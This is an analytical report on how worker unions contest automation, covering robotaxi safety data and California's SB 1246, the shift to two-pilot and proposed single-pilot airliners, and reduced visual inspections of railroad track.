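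None of this work is fully independent of Waymo. Teoh and colleagues got the mileage from Waymo, because the federal government doesn't require anyone to report it. If Waymo overstated its miles, these crash rates would all be too low. Two of the IIHS researchers had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. But the IIHS probably has little reason to flatter a carmaker, since it is funded by insurers, who pay when cars crash.

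### What critics say about the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) accepts the IIHS result but argues that human drivers set far too low a standard. The figures for human drivers include people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Teoh and colleagues themselves make a similar point, saying that crashing less often than people do doesn't by itself make a robotaxi "safe".

The unions care most about how robotaxis compare with professional drivers. Waymo says in its FAQ that no public data allow the same comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. These drivers may well crash less often than the average motorist, or more often because they drive tired and at night. Waymo also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

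Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. Of its 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. That is a benefit if the empty car replaces one with a driver in it, but not if it adds to traffic.

The data are too limited to show much about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so Waymo's record of none could easily be luck. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Results for smaller groups can be inconclusive. The IIHS found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists for Waymo than for human drivers, but there were only three such crashes. Waymo's larger data set shows 86% fewer crashes that injured a cyclist.

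Waymo's safety record doesn't show how safe other companies' robotaxis are. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, didn't publish enough mileage data for the IIHS to calculate its crash rate. About 35% of the incidents Cruise reported were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) looks at driverless cars more generally, but it compares the types of crashes they have with those of human drivers, so it can't show how often either crashes.

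### Failures that crash rates miss

Cruise had the most damaging failure. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The California DMV said Cruise at first showed it video that ended before the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, and in 2024 the company agreed to federal penalties for failing to report the crash fully. Cruise's owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi business.

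Waymo's problems have mostly been less violent. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stopped about 1,500 of its cars, some in front of fire engines and ambulances. Emergency staff who called for help waited on hold for as long as 53 minutes. Waymo also recalled its software that month because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, in some cases after an earlier update that was supposed to prevent this. It usually carries out such recalls by updating the cars remotely.

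| Failure | Who brought it to light | Would an alert person at the controls have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, 2023 | Regulators | The dragging, probably; the first impact, probably not |
| Cruise leaves the dragging out of its reports | Regulators | No |
| More than 70 cases of driverless cars obstructing San Francisco fire and medical crews, 2023 | The fire department | Mostly |
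| Waymo cars hit gates and chains, leading to a 2025 recall | The federal road safety agency | Probably, since these were slow crashes |
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, 2025 | A video from Atlanta and a school district's cameras in Austin | Usually |
| Waymo cars stall in a power cut, 2025 | City officials and emergency staff | Yes, by driving them away |
| Waymo car hits a nine-year-old near a school, 2026 | Waymo reported it | Unclear, as the person would have had to brake sooner than the software |

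The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the crash in which the child had minor injuries. Drivers' unions publicised many of these failures but don't seem to have discovered any of them. Firefighters and school officials, whose jobs robotaxis don't threaten, found many of them.

Federal rules require companies to report collisions but not unplanned stops, so crash statistics don't cover the blocked fire engines. *Congressman wants to know how often driverless cars block police, public transit* (Shaban, 2025) describes a bill that would make companies report their mileage and these stops. Reports by Shaban's television station, NBC Bay Area, had drawn attention to the problem. Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026).

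The table gives good reason to have a person in the car, as long as that person is alert. The worst counterexample is from Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Monitoring a car that needs help once every few thousand miles is dull, and the person doing it could easily stop paying attention.

The IIHS data are weak evidence that safety drivers help. Among crashes worth reporting to the police, the automated car was the one that ran into something in 11 of 64 cases involving driverless Waymos and 1 of 41 cases with only a safety driver in the vehicle. These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, and the second group includes other companies' cars, so the difference may have another cause.

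### Senator Cortese's bill on remote staff

Driverless cars still depend on people. When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, a remote assistant can give it guidance, such as which way to go round an obstacle. Some of these assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo says the assistants don't steer the cars.

In 2026 Senator Dave Cortese proposed regulating this work instead of requiring a person in each car. SEIU California, part of the Service Employees International Union, sponsored his bill, SB 1246, and the Teamsters, the state's firefighters and several road safety groups supported it. Most opponents were companies and business groups, but the United Spinal Association, which represents people with disabilities, also opposed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes the March version, which changed a great deal before Newsom signed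 the bill on 30 September. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text.

| | March version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Where remote staff work | All in the United States, with a California licence | Only staff who drive cars remotely must be in the United States, with a licence valid in California |
| Number of remote staff | At least one for every three robotaxis | Enough to respond immediately to all calls |
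| Help at the scene | A technician within ten minutes | A technician sets off immediately, and the DMV must publish guidelines on reasonable response times |
| Moving a stuck car | Every car needs an emergency steering wheel | Remote staff must be able to move a car that has no controls, put it in neutral or turn it off |
| Blocking emergency crews | $10,000 for any obstruction | Up to $10,000 if it lasts more than 30 minutes |

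The requirement for enough staff addresses a documented hazard, the 53-minute wait on hold. A separate law already required companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, but it took effect only in July 2026, after the power cut.

The fixed ratio is harder to justify. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,500 cars stall at once and each needs three minutes of an assistant's time. With 50 assistants, clearing them all would take 90 minutes. The ratio would require 500 assistants, who could do it in nine. But on an ordinary day the company would be paying most of the 500 to do nothing. Keeping reserve staff on call would be cheaper, and programming the cars to handle dead traffic lights would be better still. The final law lets each company plan for the largest number of cars that might need help at once. That makes more sense than the ratio, though a company could underestimate the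 number to save money.

The ten-minute limit also started from a real problem. In August 2025 a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. But nobody showed that ten minutes was the right number, and in remote areas no company could have met it. The opponents were careless too. They said that some California motorway exits are more than 60 miles apart, citing exits 50 and 78 on Interstate 40. California numbers its exits by the mile, so those two are about 28 miles apart, which is still too far for a technician to drive in ten minutes.

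The proposal to keep all remote staff in the United States has the least evidence behind it. Supporters worried about connection delays, which would be dangerous if someone abroad were steering. An assistant who only gives advice can tolerate a short delay, though, and the committee's analysis doesn't describe any crash that an overseas assistant caused. The requirement would have created American jobs that unions could organise. The final law applies it only to people who drive the cars remotely.

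Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised the original bill for setting arbitrary requirements instead of performance standards. Legislators removed most of what the foundation and the companies disliked, but they also weakened a useful provision, the fine for blocking emergency crews. International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the fine now applies only after 30 minutes. A person in cardiac arrest can die within 10 minutes, so a company could fatally delay an ambulance and owe nothing under this provision.

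The law takes effect in July 2028. Its opening section lists "the displacement of workers employed in the transportation industry" among its reasons, but none of its main provisions keeps a driver in a job, so it is a much smaller victory for the Teamsters than a human-presence rule would be. It is a better-targeted response to the blocked fire engines, because a remote worker who answers at once can move a stalled car for a fraction of the cost of putting a driver in every car.

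### The safety cost of delay

If robotaxis crash less than people, keeping them out of a city means that some people get hurt who otherwise would not. A rough estimate is

injury crashes prevented = M × (r × h − w)

M is the number of miles, in millions, that robotaxis would drive, and r is the number of human-driven miles each robotaxi mile replaces. The human rate of injury crashes per million miles is h, and Waymo's rate is w.

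Take a city where Waymo would drive 20 million miles a year, about its pace in Austin in the spring of 2026. Waymo's rate is 0.67. The human rate is either Waymo's figure of 3.77 or the lower IIHS figure of 1.49. A one-year delay would then lead to this many extra injury crashes:

| | Waymo's human rate | IIHS human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each robotaxi mile replaces one human mile | 62 | 16 |
| Each robotaxi mile replaces half a human mile | 24 | 2 |

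With one-for-one replacement, Waymo's figures also imply about four more crashes with serious injury or death, or about two at Phoenix's rates and seven at San Francisco's. This roughly matches Waymo's own estimate that its whole fleet, driving over 4 million miles a week, prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days.

The second row matters because a robotaxi mile doesn't always replace a human-driven mile. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and robotaxis drive empty between trips. On the IIHS figures, robotaxis would cause more injury crashes than they prevent if each of their miles replaced less than about 0.45 human-driven miles. On Waymo's figures, the threshold is about 0.18. Waymo's lower crash rate is not in doubt, but nobody has measured well how many human-driven miles each robotaxi mile replaces, so the harm from delaying robotaxis is uncertain.

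The estimate assumes that Waymo would be as safe in a new city as in its current ones, and that a human-presence rule would keep its cars out. If the company operated with monitors on board, the rule would do less harm. The estimate also applies only to Waymo. A state that had delayed Cruise in 2023 might have prevented an injury, and many of the bills that unions blocked would have let in other companies too. Legislators could account for differences between companies by requiring each one to publish its miles and crashes before removing its safety drivers.

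Boston and Minneapolis have a better reason for caution than most cities, because Waymo's main cities get little snow. Unions say driverless cars can't handle severe weather, and Waymo's published comparison can't show whether that is true. A city council could require a safety driver through the first winter or two, then drop the requirement if the cars did as well in snow as they do in Phoenix. The Teamsters are suing to repeal California's new truck rules, which also start with safety drivers and let companies remove them later.

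## Pilots' unions and airliners with one pilot at the controls

Pilots' unions are defending an existing rule that requires a human presence, whereas the Teamsters have mostly had to ask for one. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet flight. Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The unions call this dangerous, and a 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) supported many of their concerns.

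American pilots' unions had given a similar warning decades earlier, when manufacturers wanted to remove the third person from the cockpit. A presidential task force rejected the warning in 1981.

### The third person in the cockpit

The third person was usually a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. From 1948, American regulators required one on any airliner heavier than 80,000 pounds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began to judge each design by the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967, each with a crew of two.

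The unions kept a third crew member on some 737s through bargaining and arbitration. United Airlines flew its 737s with three people in the cockpit until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, and Eastern agreed under union pressure to have three on the new 757. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, now gives a different account in *Aviation's Safeguard*, writing that Boeing required three people on the first 737s, partly because of union policy. That account is inconsistent with the FAA's approval of the 737 for a crew of two.

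Manufacturers had money at stake too. Boeing's photograph caption *767-300 Flight Deck* explains that the company wanted a two-person cockpit to reduce weight and airlines' operating costs.

In 1980 the FAA approved a larger DC-9, the DC-9-80, for two pilots, and ALPA objected. President Reagan appointed the task force after a deal with the union that averted a walkout, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported. Its three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA aircraft operations chief and an Air Force general. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, compared accidents on American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

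| Accident rate | Crew of two | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on 747s, which a smaller crew would not have prevented. The last row favours the unions, but most accidents happen near airports, so a rate per hour makes aircraft that fly long routes look safer, and many of the three-person jets flew such routes.

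Some other evidence also favoured a crew of three. In voluntary incident reports, crews of two seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. When crews of three reported near collisions that they had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is roughly what one would expect if all three were equally good at spotting traffic, and it doesn't show how often the two pilots would have missed the other aircraft. Crews of three also reported more near collisions per departure.

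ALPA and United had run their own test on the 737, in which the third person spotted traffic sooner and more often than the pilots did. McLucas and colleagues were not convinced, because everyone in the cockpit had an interest in the result.

They concluded that the two safety records were "statistically indistinguishable" and that safety did not justify a third person. They also said that crews of two were "at least as safe", which doesn't strictly follow, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. But two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures by then, enough to reveal a large difference if there had been one.

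The task force thought ALPA and its opponents both had economic interests and sincere concerns about safety, and it took up several of the union's points. Its recommendations included electronic collision-avoidance systems, fewer distractions in the cockpit, and training to recognise when a colleague has become ill.

### Accidents since 1981

Two-person cockpits became standard, and flying became safer. The National Academies found that the rate at which large jets were destroyed fell only slightly over the two decades to the late 1990s. Progress was faster after that. According to Boeing data published by the Flight Safety Foundation, the worldwide accident rate for commercial jets halved in the 18 years to 2018. Airbus' *Hull Losses* gives a 2025 rate of 0.10 aircraft destroyed per million flights for the newest generation of jets, less than a third of the rate for the previous generation.

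None of these figures isolates the effect of crew size. Both generations that Airbus compares normally fly with two pilots, so the difference between them must have other causes. A third person might still have prevented a few accidents. But if the third person had been essential, one would expect a general rise in accidents, and there was none.

### What manufacturers propose now

The industry calls its first proposal extended minimum-crew operations. A solo period would work roughly like this:

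1. During the cruise, with the autopilot on and no known problems ahead, the two pilots review the aircraft, the route and the airports they could divert to.
2. One pilot leaves the cockpit to sleep.
3. The other flies alone. If something serious happens, the lone pilot ends the solo period and calls the sleeper back.
4. The sleeper wakes, recovers from any grogginess, gets a briefing and resumes work. The whole period lasts up to about two and a half hours.

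Pilots can already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone for much longer while the other slept in another part of the aircraft.

Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. The 1981 task force assumed that airlines would provide relief crews on flights of more than about eight hours. If one pilot could fly while the other slept, an airline might send two pilots on a flight that now needs three and save a third of that flight's pilot costs.

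But that saving would probably require another rule change. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same and, on that assumption, expected no economic benefit. Two pilots who take turns sleeping still can't work a 13-hour flight if the law limits them to shorter shifts. The case for the proposal therefore depends on regulators accepting sleep on board as a reason to allow longer shifts.

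A later stage would put one pilot on board for the whole flight. Some small business jets already have approval to fly this way. For airliners, designers have suggested replacing the second pilot with automation, or with someone on the ground who supervises several flights.

### The unions' campaign

ALPA has published white papers and campaigned publicly for two pilots on every flight deck. Its *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* accuses special-interest groups of trying to cut costs, and says that more than a decade of NASA and FAA research shows the risks of flying with one pilot far outweigh any benefits.

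Some of the campaign's evidence is weaker than it sounds. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* cites a survey in which nearly 80% of American adults said that remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. Remote operation is a different proposal from letting one of the two pilots on board sleep. The same page says data show that one person can't fly an airliner safely, but when one pilot falls ill, the other has to fly alone and usually does so safely.

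ALPA also estimates that pilots have prevented accidents in some 50 million malfunctions, and credits this to teams of at least two. Since modern airliners fly with at least two pilots, the estimate can't show how many of those malfunctions one pilot could have handled.

The NASA research gives the union some support. ALPA's white paper on single-pilot flying reports that two-pilot crews kept to their flight path better than reduced crews. Werfelman (2018) quotes NASA researchers who found that people were critical to safe recoveries from abnormal conditions, "even in" single-pilot operations. That finding is a good reason to keep a human in the cockpit, but it also implies that a single pilot sometimes recovered safely.

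Accident records for business jets also don't settle whether two pilots are safer than one. AIN (2015), an aviation news publisher, examined 107 accidents from 1977 to 2014 and found only a slight advantage for crews of two. Half of the 40 single-pilot accidents were fatal, compared with 45% of the 67 two-pilot accidents. Those percentages measure how often accidents were fatal, but determining which crews had accidents more often would require the number of flights each kind made.

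### How the European study worked

Manufacturers approached EASA about reducing crews, and the agency commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers first described what two pilots do in about 25 situations, from an ordinary radio call to a fire. They then asked what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They used earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey and two simulator experiments.

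Of the online survey's 6,300 respondents, 4,161 gave information about a pilot becoming incapacitated or impaired. In one experiment, crews in an Airbus A320 simulator went through solo periods designed to test fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking up. In the other, pilots in an A350 simulator dealt with technical failures and a medical emergency in the cabin.

Rutten and colleagues warn readers to interpret the A320 experiment's results with caution because few people took part. They report that 80% of crews felt highly fatigued during the solo period. If there had been ten crews, that would be eight, and the true share among all crews could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

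### Incapacitation and fatigue

A pilot can easily notice a colleague collapsing, but confusion, drowsiness or a mild stroke is harder to spot. In an older simulation of such subtle cases, the other pilot took an average of a minute and a half to notice, and sometimes as long as four minutes.

Manufacturers plan to use equipment to monitor the lone pilot. Cameras can track how often the pilot blinks and how far the eyelids close, but they may not work reliably in all light or through sunglasses. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of impairment. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a problem that began at a random moment would then go unnoticed for seven or eight minutes on average. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew to do these checks.

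A companion report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), used the survey to estimate that pilots notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect about one solo period in 200. Subtle incapacitation is much more common than sudden medical collapse, and much of it is probably tiredness. However, the survey didn't define "subtle", and pilots who had an incident to report or a strong view of the proposal may have been more likely to answer.

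The companion report also has the best evidence for keeping a second pilot. In the 1980s, American investigators recorded 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights. These led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and in every one the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. The charter aircraft had far less automation than a modern airliner. The comparison also applies mainly to the proposal for one pilot on board, since a sleeping second pilot would be slower to help than one in the next seat but far better than none.

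The A320 simulator experiment gave some support to the fear that a lone pilot would struggle to stay alert. Pilots said they were bored, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Their comfortable workload may have made it harder to stay awake.

### Workload, mistakes and waking up

When something went wrong in the A350 simulator, the lone pilot's workload could become high, though it varied a lot between crews. In the medical emergency, pilots who anticipated trouble and called their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited.

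One pilot in that scenario at first chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. A single error doesn't show how often this would happen, but it is the kind that a second pilot is there to catch. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this cross-checking. Software can check predictable tasks, such as a performance calculation, more easily than a judgement about where to land.

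People also think less clearly just after waking, an effect researchers call sleep inertia. Earlier studies suggest it can last up to 35 minutes, so a pilot called from bed should not immediately fly or make decisions. Most pilots in the A350 experiment found it hard to follow a fixed waiting period. Several thought it unrealistic to expect pilots to wait in an emergency, especially if the captain had been the one asleep.

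The A320 experiment found no measurable effect of sleep inertia. Crews also handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did without one. But the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test how a lone pilot would handle a fire while the other was still in bed. Crews said they found it difficult to work as a team again after the interruption.

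A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave a sleeping pilot even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act. The pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and find the mask within that time. Relief pilots asleep on today's long flights face the same danger, but two other pilots are awake at the controls.

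A more ordinary problem is that a pilot flying alone must stay strapped in and so cannot use the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is about as long as a solo period.

### What the conclusion means

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA adds in its summary that the conclusion takes the current cockpit design as a reference and holds "within the limits of the research".

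The researchers asked whether anyone had shown that one pilot with a sleeping colleague would be as safe as two pilots awake, and nobody had. This doesn't mean the proposal is dangerous. The researchers didn't estimate how many more accidents it would cause, and their small experiment could have missed a harmful effect as easily as it could have exaggerated one.

The manufacturers are partly responsible for that. They told the researchers that new aircraft would monitor the lone pilot and help the second one catch up after waking, but didn't give details of the systems. Rutten and colleagues repeatedly had to write that they could not estimate how well these would work. The systems may have been unfinished or commercially secret. Either way, the researchers had to judge the proposal without the equipment meant to make it safe.

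The unions read more into Rutten and colleagues' conclusion than it contains. International federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) quoted it accurately in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. But the paper then says that IFALPA "concurs" that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels", which Rutten and colleagues had not said.

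### How far the unions took part

The pilots' unions IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, belonged to a group that reviewed the study and advised the researchers who ran it. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) lists both unions as attending all three of the group's workshops, along with the manufacturer Dassault and the airlines' international association. Airbus was also a member but is listed only for the third workshop, in January 2025, when the researchers presented their experimental results.

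This looks like the contest between opposed advocates that economists recommend, except that the manufacturers kept back the evidence most likely to help them.

The unions' members also had influence as research subjects, because pilots answered the survey and flew the simulators. Some of the findings most favourable to the unions, such as the high fatigue, came from pilots' own accounts of how they felt. The pilots knew what the experiment was about, and many had jobs at stake, so the task force's objection to the old 737 test applies too. The findings on sleep inertia and on how closely colleagues watch each other are harder to dismiss because they rest partly on earlier research.

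Because the subject was sensitive, EASA asked the researchers not to promote the study on LinkedIn and decided they would not present it at public events. A public meeting planned for the end of the study became a restricted one with 28 participants.

### Why the second warning did better

Pilots had jobs to protect in both disputes, so self-interest can't explain why one warning failed and the other won support. The evidence was very different. By 1981 two-person jets had been flying for about 15 years, and anyone who thought them dangerous had to explain their accident record. No airline has a comparable record of flights in which one pilot is alone at the controls for hours while the other sleeps.

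Removing the flight engineer still left two pilots who could check each other's work and take over if one became ill, but removing the second pilot, even for two hours, takes away the person who provides that check and backup.

Manufacturers were more open in 1981. McLucas and colleagues visited their factories, examined mock-ups of the new cockpits and took part in simulator demonstrations of the 767. Because they had seen the automation, they could question the claim that it had reduced the workload.

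The two inquiries also put the burden of proof on different sides. The task force asked whether safety justified adding a third person, so a lack of clear evidence counted against the union, whereas the European researchers asked whether a smaller crew would be equally safe, which left the manufacturers to prove their case. The European approach makes more sense for an arrangement that airlines have never tried, but it would have been hard to justify for two-person jets that had already made millions of flights.

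Pilots' opinions alone would not have distinguished the two cases. The task force noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots who already flew in two-person crews thought they were. Some of today's opposition to single-pilot airliners may likewise come from pilots preferring what they are used to.

### EASA's next steps

After the study, EASA turned to what it calls the "smart cockpit". Its 2025 safety plan concentrates on technology that reduces workload and monitors alertness in cockpits with two pilots at the controls. The agency will consider smaller crews only if data from normal flights show that the technology improves safety. *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert) reports that EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first. Britain would face an extra step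 because its two-pilot requirement is in legislation (Harris, 2023, *Single-pilot airline operations*).

EASA's plan could produce some of the missing evidence without leaving a pilot alone at the controls. An airline could run an alertness monitor on ordinary long flights and compare it with the second pilot, counting how often each detected that the other pilot was drowsy, how quickly, and how many false alarms the monitor gave. These flights would be a poor test of how boredom affects a pilot sitting alone for two hours, so researchers would also need larger simulator studies with the manufacturers' actual equipment.

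The unions may not accept the results. In 1981 ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary. But in an August 2025 ICAO paper, IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA doubt that the risks of flying with one pilot at the controls could ever become tolerable. They cite the lack of proper data on the effects of working alone in a cockpit as a reason to oppose the change, but also say it is unclear how anyone could collect such data.

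## Track inspectors and automated rail inspection

American railroads want machines to take over some of the track inspections that people now do. The inspectors' union wants the machines used in addition to the existing inspections. Railroads began testing reduced inspections in 2018, whereas no airline has a record of flights in which one pilot is alone in the cockpit for hours while the other sleeps. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, gave the railroads part of what they had asked for.

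### What machines measure and what people find

The machines measure the shape of the track, which engineers call its geometry:

- gauge, the distance between the two rails
- alignment, how straight the rails are
- crosslevel, the difference in height between the two rails
- profile, how level each rail is along its length
- warp, how much the crosslevel changes over a short distance

Sensors on a railcar or locomotive take these measurements while the train runs normally. They can detect a change in gauge of 0.04 inches, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021). An inspector on foot with good hand tools is more likely to measure to within an eighth of an inch, and one riding in a truck with rail wheels can easily see only larger faults.

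The same machines do not look for rotten ties, loose fasteners, washed-out ballast or blocked drains, and they can't inspect turnouts, where one track splits from another. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) acknowledges that people are best at checking turnouts and vegetation. Other machines use cameras, lasers or radar to look for some of these problems, but the FRA's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress, says that no combination of current technologies can detect every defect the safety rules cover.

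The track workers' union, BMWED, part of the Teamsters, argues that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that only people can find the rest. The figure doesn't match what inspectors find in practice. In the railroads' own tests, at least 96% of the defects inspectors found had nothing to do with track geometry.

The 26% may instead be the share of defect types that the machines can detect. A letter from senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2025) lists 17 types of problem that inspectors look for besides geometry. The FRA counts six types of geometry defect, so the machines would cover 6 of 23 types, or 26%. That share doesn't reflect how common each type is or how likely it is to derail a train.

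### What each side stands to gain

Federal rules require inspectors to check busy main lines twice a week. Railroads may already run automated inspection machines as often as they like, and all the largest railroads use them. As the union points out, railroads need the government's permission only to send inspectors out less often. The dispute is about how many human inspections railroads can drop once the machines are running.

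Doing fewer visual inspections saves labour. In the tests, the time inspectors spent on the track fell by about a quarter after visual inspections went down to once a week. The railroads also count the reduced time on the track as a safety benefit, because inspectors work where trains can hit them.

The union's proposal would give its members more work, because more machine runs would find more defects for inspectors to verify and track crews to repair. But that interest doesn't make the union's main argument wrong. If inspectors come half as often, the average time before anyone has a chance to see a broken fastener doubles, and a machine that measures only geometry doesn't shorten it. With evenly spaced inspections, the average is under two days at two inspections a week, three and a half days at one a week, and more than seven days at two a month.

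### The test programmes

The FRA approved the first test in September 2018, on BNSF Railway lines in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming. It did not ask for public comment first. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge to the approval. Five other large railroads then ran tests: Norfolk Southern, CSX, Union Pacific, Canadian National and Canadian Pacific.

Each test had phases, like Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. A railroad that met its safety targets could move on to a phase with more machine runs and fewer visual inspections. The railroads had expected to finish in 12 to 18 months, but most took more than two years.

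MxV Rail, a research company that the Association of American Railroads owns, analysed the data. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025), a public comment in favour of fewer visual inspections, gives its results:

| | Before the tests | During the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per 100 miles of inspected track | 3.08 | 0.24 |
| Track-caused derailments on main lines, per year | 11 | 3 |
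| Geometry defects that inspectors found | 422 | 238 |
| Other defects that inspectors found | 10,645 | 14,831 |

The first row must refer mainly to geometry. Its 92% drop is too large to be a fluke, and it makes sense because a machine that detects a small deviation lets the railroad repair it before it becomes a defect. The fall in derailments, from 11 to 3, is less certain. If both figures are counts from a single year, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Track-caused derailments were also falling across the country, from 695 in 2011 to 382 in 2020. Still, Reason Foundation reports that none of the three remaining derailments came from the kind of defect the machines are designed to detect.

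These results are good evidence for adding machines, which the union already supports, but much weaker evidence for removing inspectors, because the tests added machines and cut visual inspections at the same time, and some railroads hardly cut the inspections. CSX never went below two visual inspections a week during its 32-month test.

The last row of the table bears more directly on the dispute, but it could support either side. Inspectors found 39% more defects of other kinds during the tests. They may have had more time to look closely at turnouts, as the railroads had hoped, but the track may also have been getting worse, or they may have inspected more of it. Norfolk Southern (2025), however, cites FRA data showing fewer visual defects as its own test went on. The track may have improved, or fewer inspections may have caught fewer defects.

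A better test would run the machines equally often on similar lines and randomly assign each line one or two visual inspections a week. Government inspectors could then walk both groups of lines and count the remaining defects. FRA inspectors checked the track at the start of each test and verified some of the machines' measurements, but the published results include no such comparison.

### BNSF's waiver and the failed committee

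BNSF finished its test in January 2021 and moved straight to a waiver, which covered the test lines and its main route from Chicago to Los Angeles. The FRA made the waiver depend on how many geometry defects the machines found, how severe they were, and how many defects inspectors found by eye.

The FRA then refused to let BNSF extend the waiver to more of its network. According to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*, one of the agency's reasons was that an advisory committee was still working on a recommendation. The FRA also refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver in 2022.

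The committee included railroads and unions, and could make a recommendation only by consensus. Its working group met 11 times over five years. In October 2023 the FRA showed the group an analysis of all the test data, which found "potential safety benefits" from the machines but also a need for more evidence. The members agreed that the machines made track safer, but could not agree on what should happen to visual inspections. The committee closed the task in March 2024 without a recommendation.

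Waiting for consensus favored the unions. The rule of two inspections a week stayed in force while the committee talked, so the unions could keep it by not agreeing to anything else. The railroads could also refuse to compromise, but delay worked against them. In June 2024, a federal appeals court held that the FRA's refusal to expand BNSF's waiver was "arbitrary and capricious" (Judge Smith, 2024).

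That October, the FRA proposed its own rule, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024). It would have required railroads to run the machines at least three times a year on busy lines and on those carrying passengers or hazardous materials, and to act on any defect within an hour of the machine passing over it. Visual inspections would have continued as before. The FRA noted that railroads were already running the machines at least that often, so the main change was the one-hour limit. The agency expected railroads to hire 94 more maintenance workers to meet the limit, and estimated the rule's total cost at about $123 million over ten years.

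FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks* describes the proposal as a rule that automation must not eliminate jobs. The proposal's main provisions do not require that, but leaving visual inspections unchanged would have had much the same effect. The proposal was close to what the union wanted.

### The decision of December 2025

In April 2025, under a new administration, the Association of American Railroads asked for an industry-wide waiver in Gordon's *TGMS Waiver Petition* (2025). The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) answered on 5 December with a letter that granted a smaller change:

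| | Existing rule | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Machine inspections | Not usually required | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to act on a geometry defect the machine finds | No separate limit for machines on most lines | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a severe one | No separate limit for machines on most lines | 48 hours | Immediately |
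| If there are too many defects | Not applicable | Lose the waiver after two bad months | Return to two visual inspections the next week |

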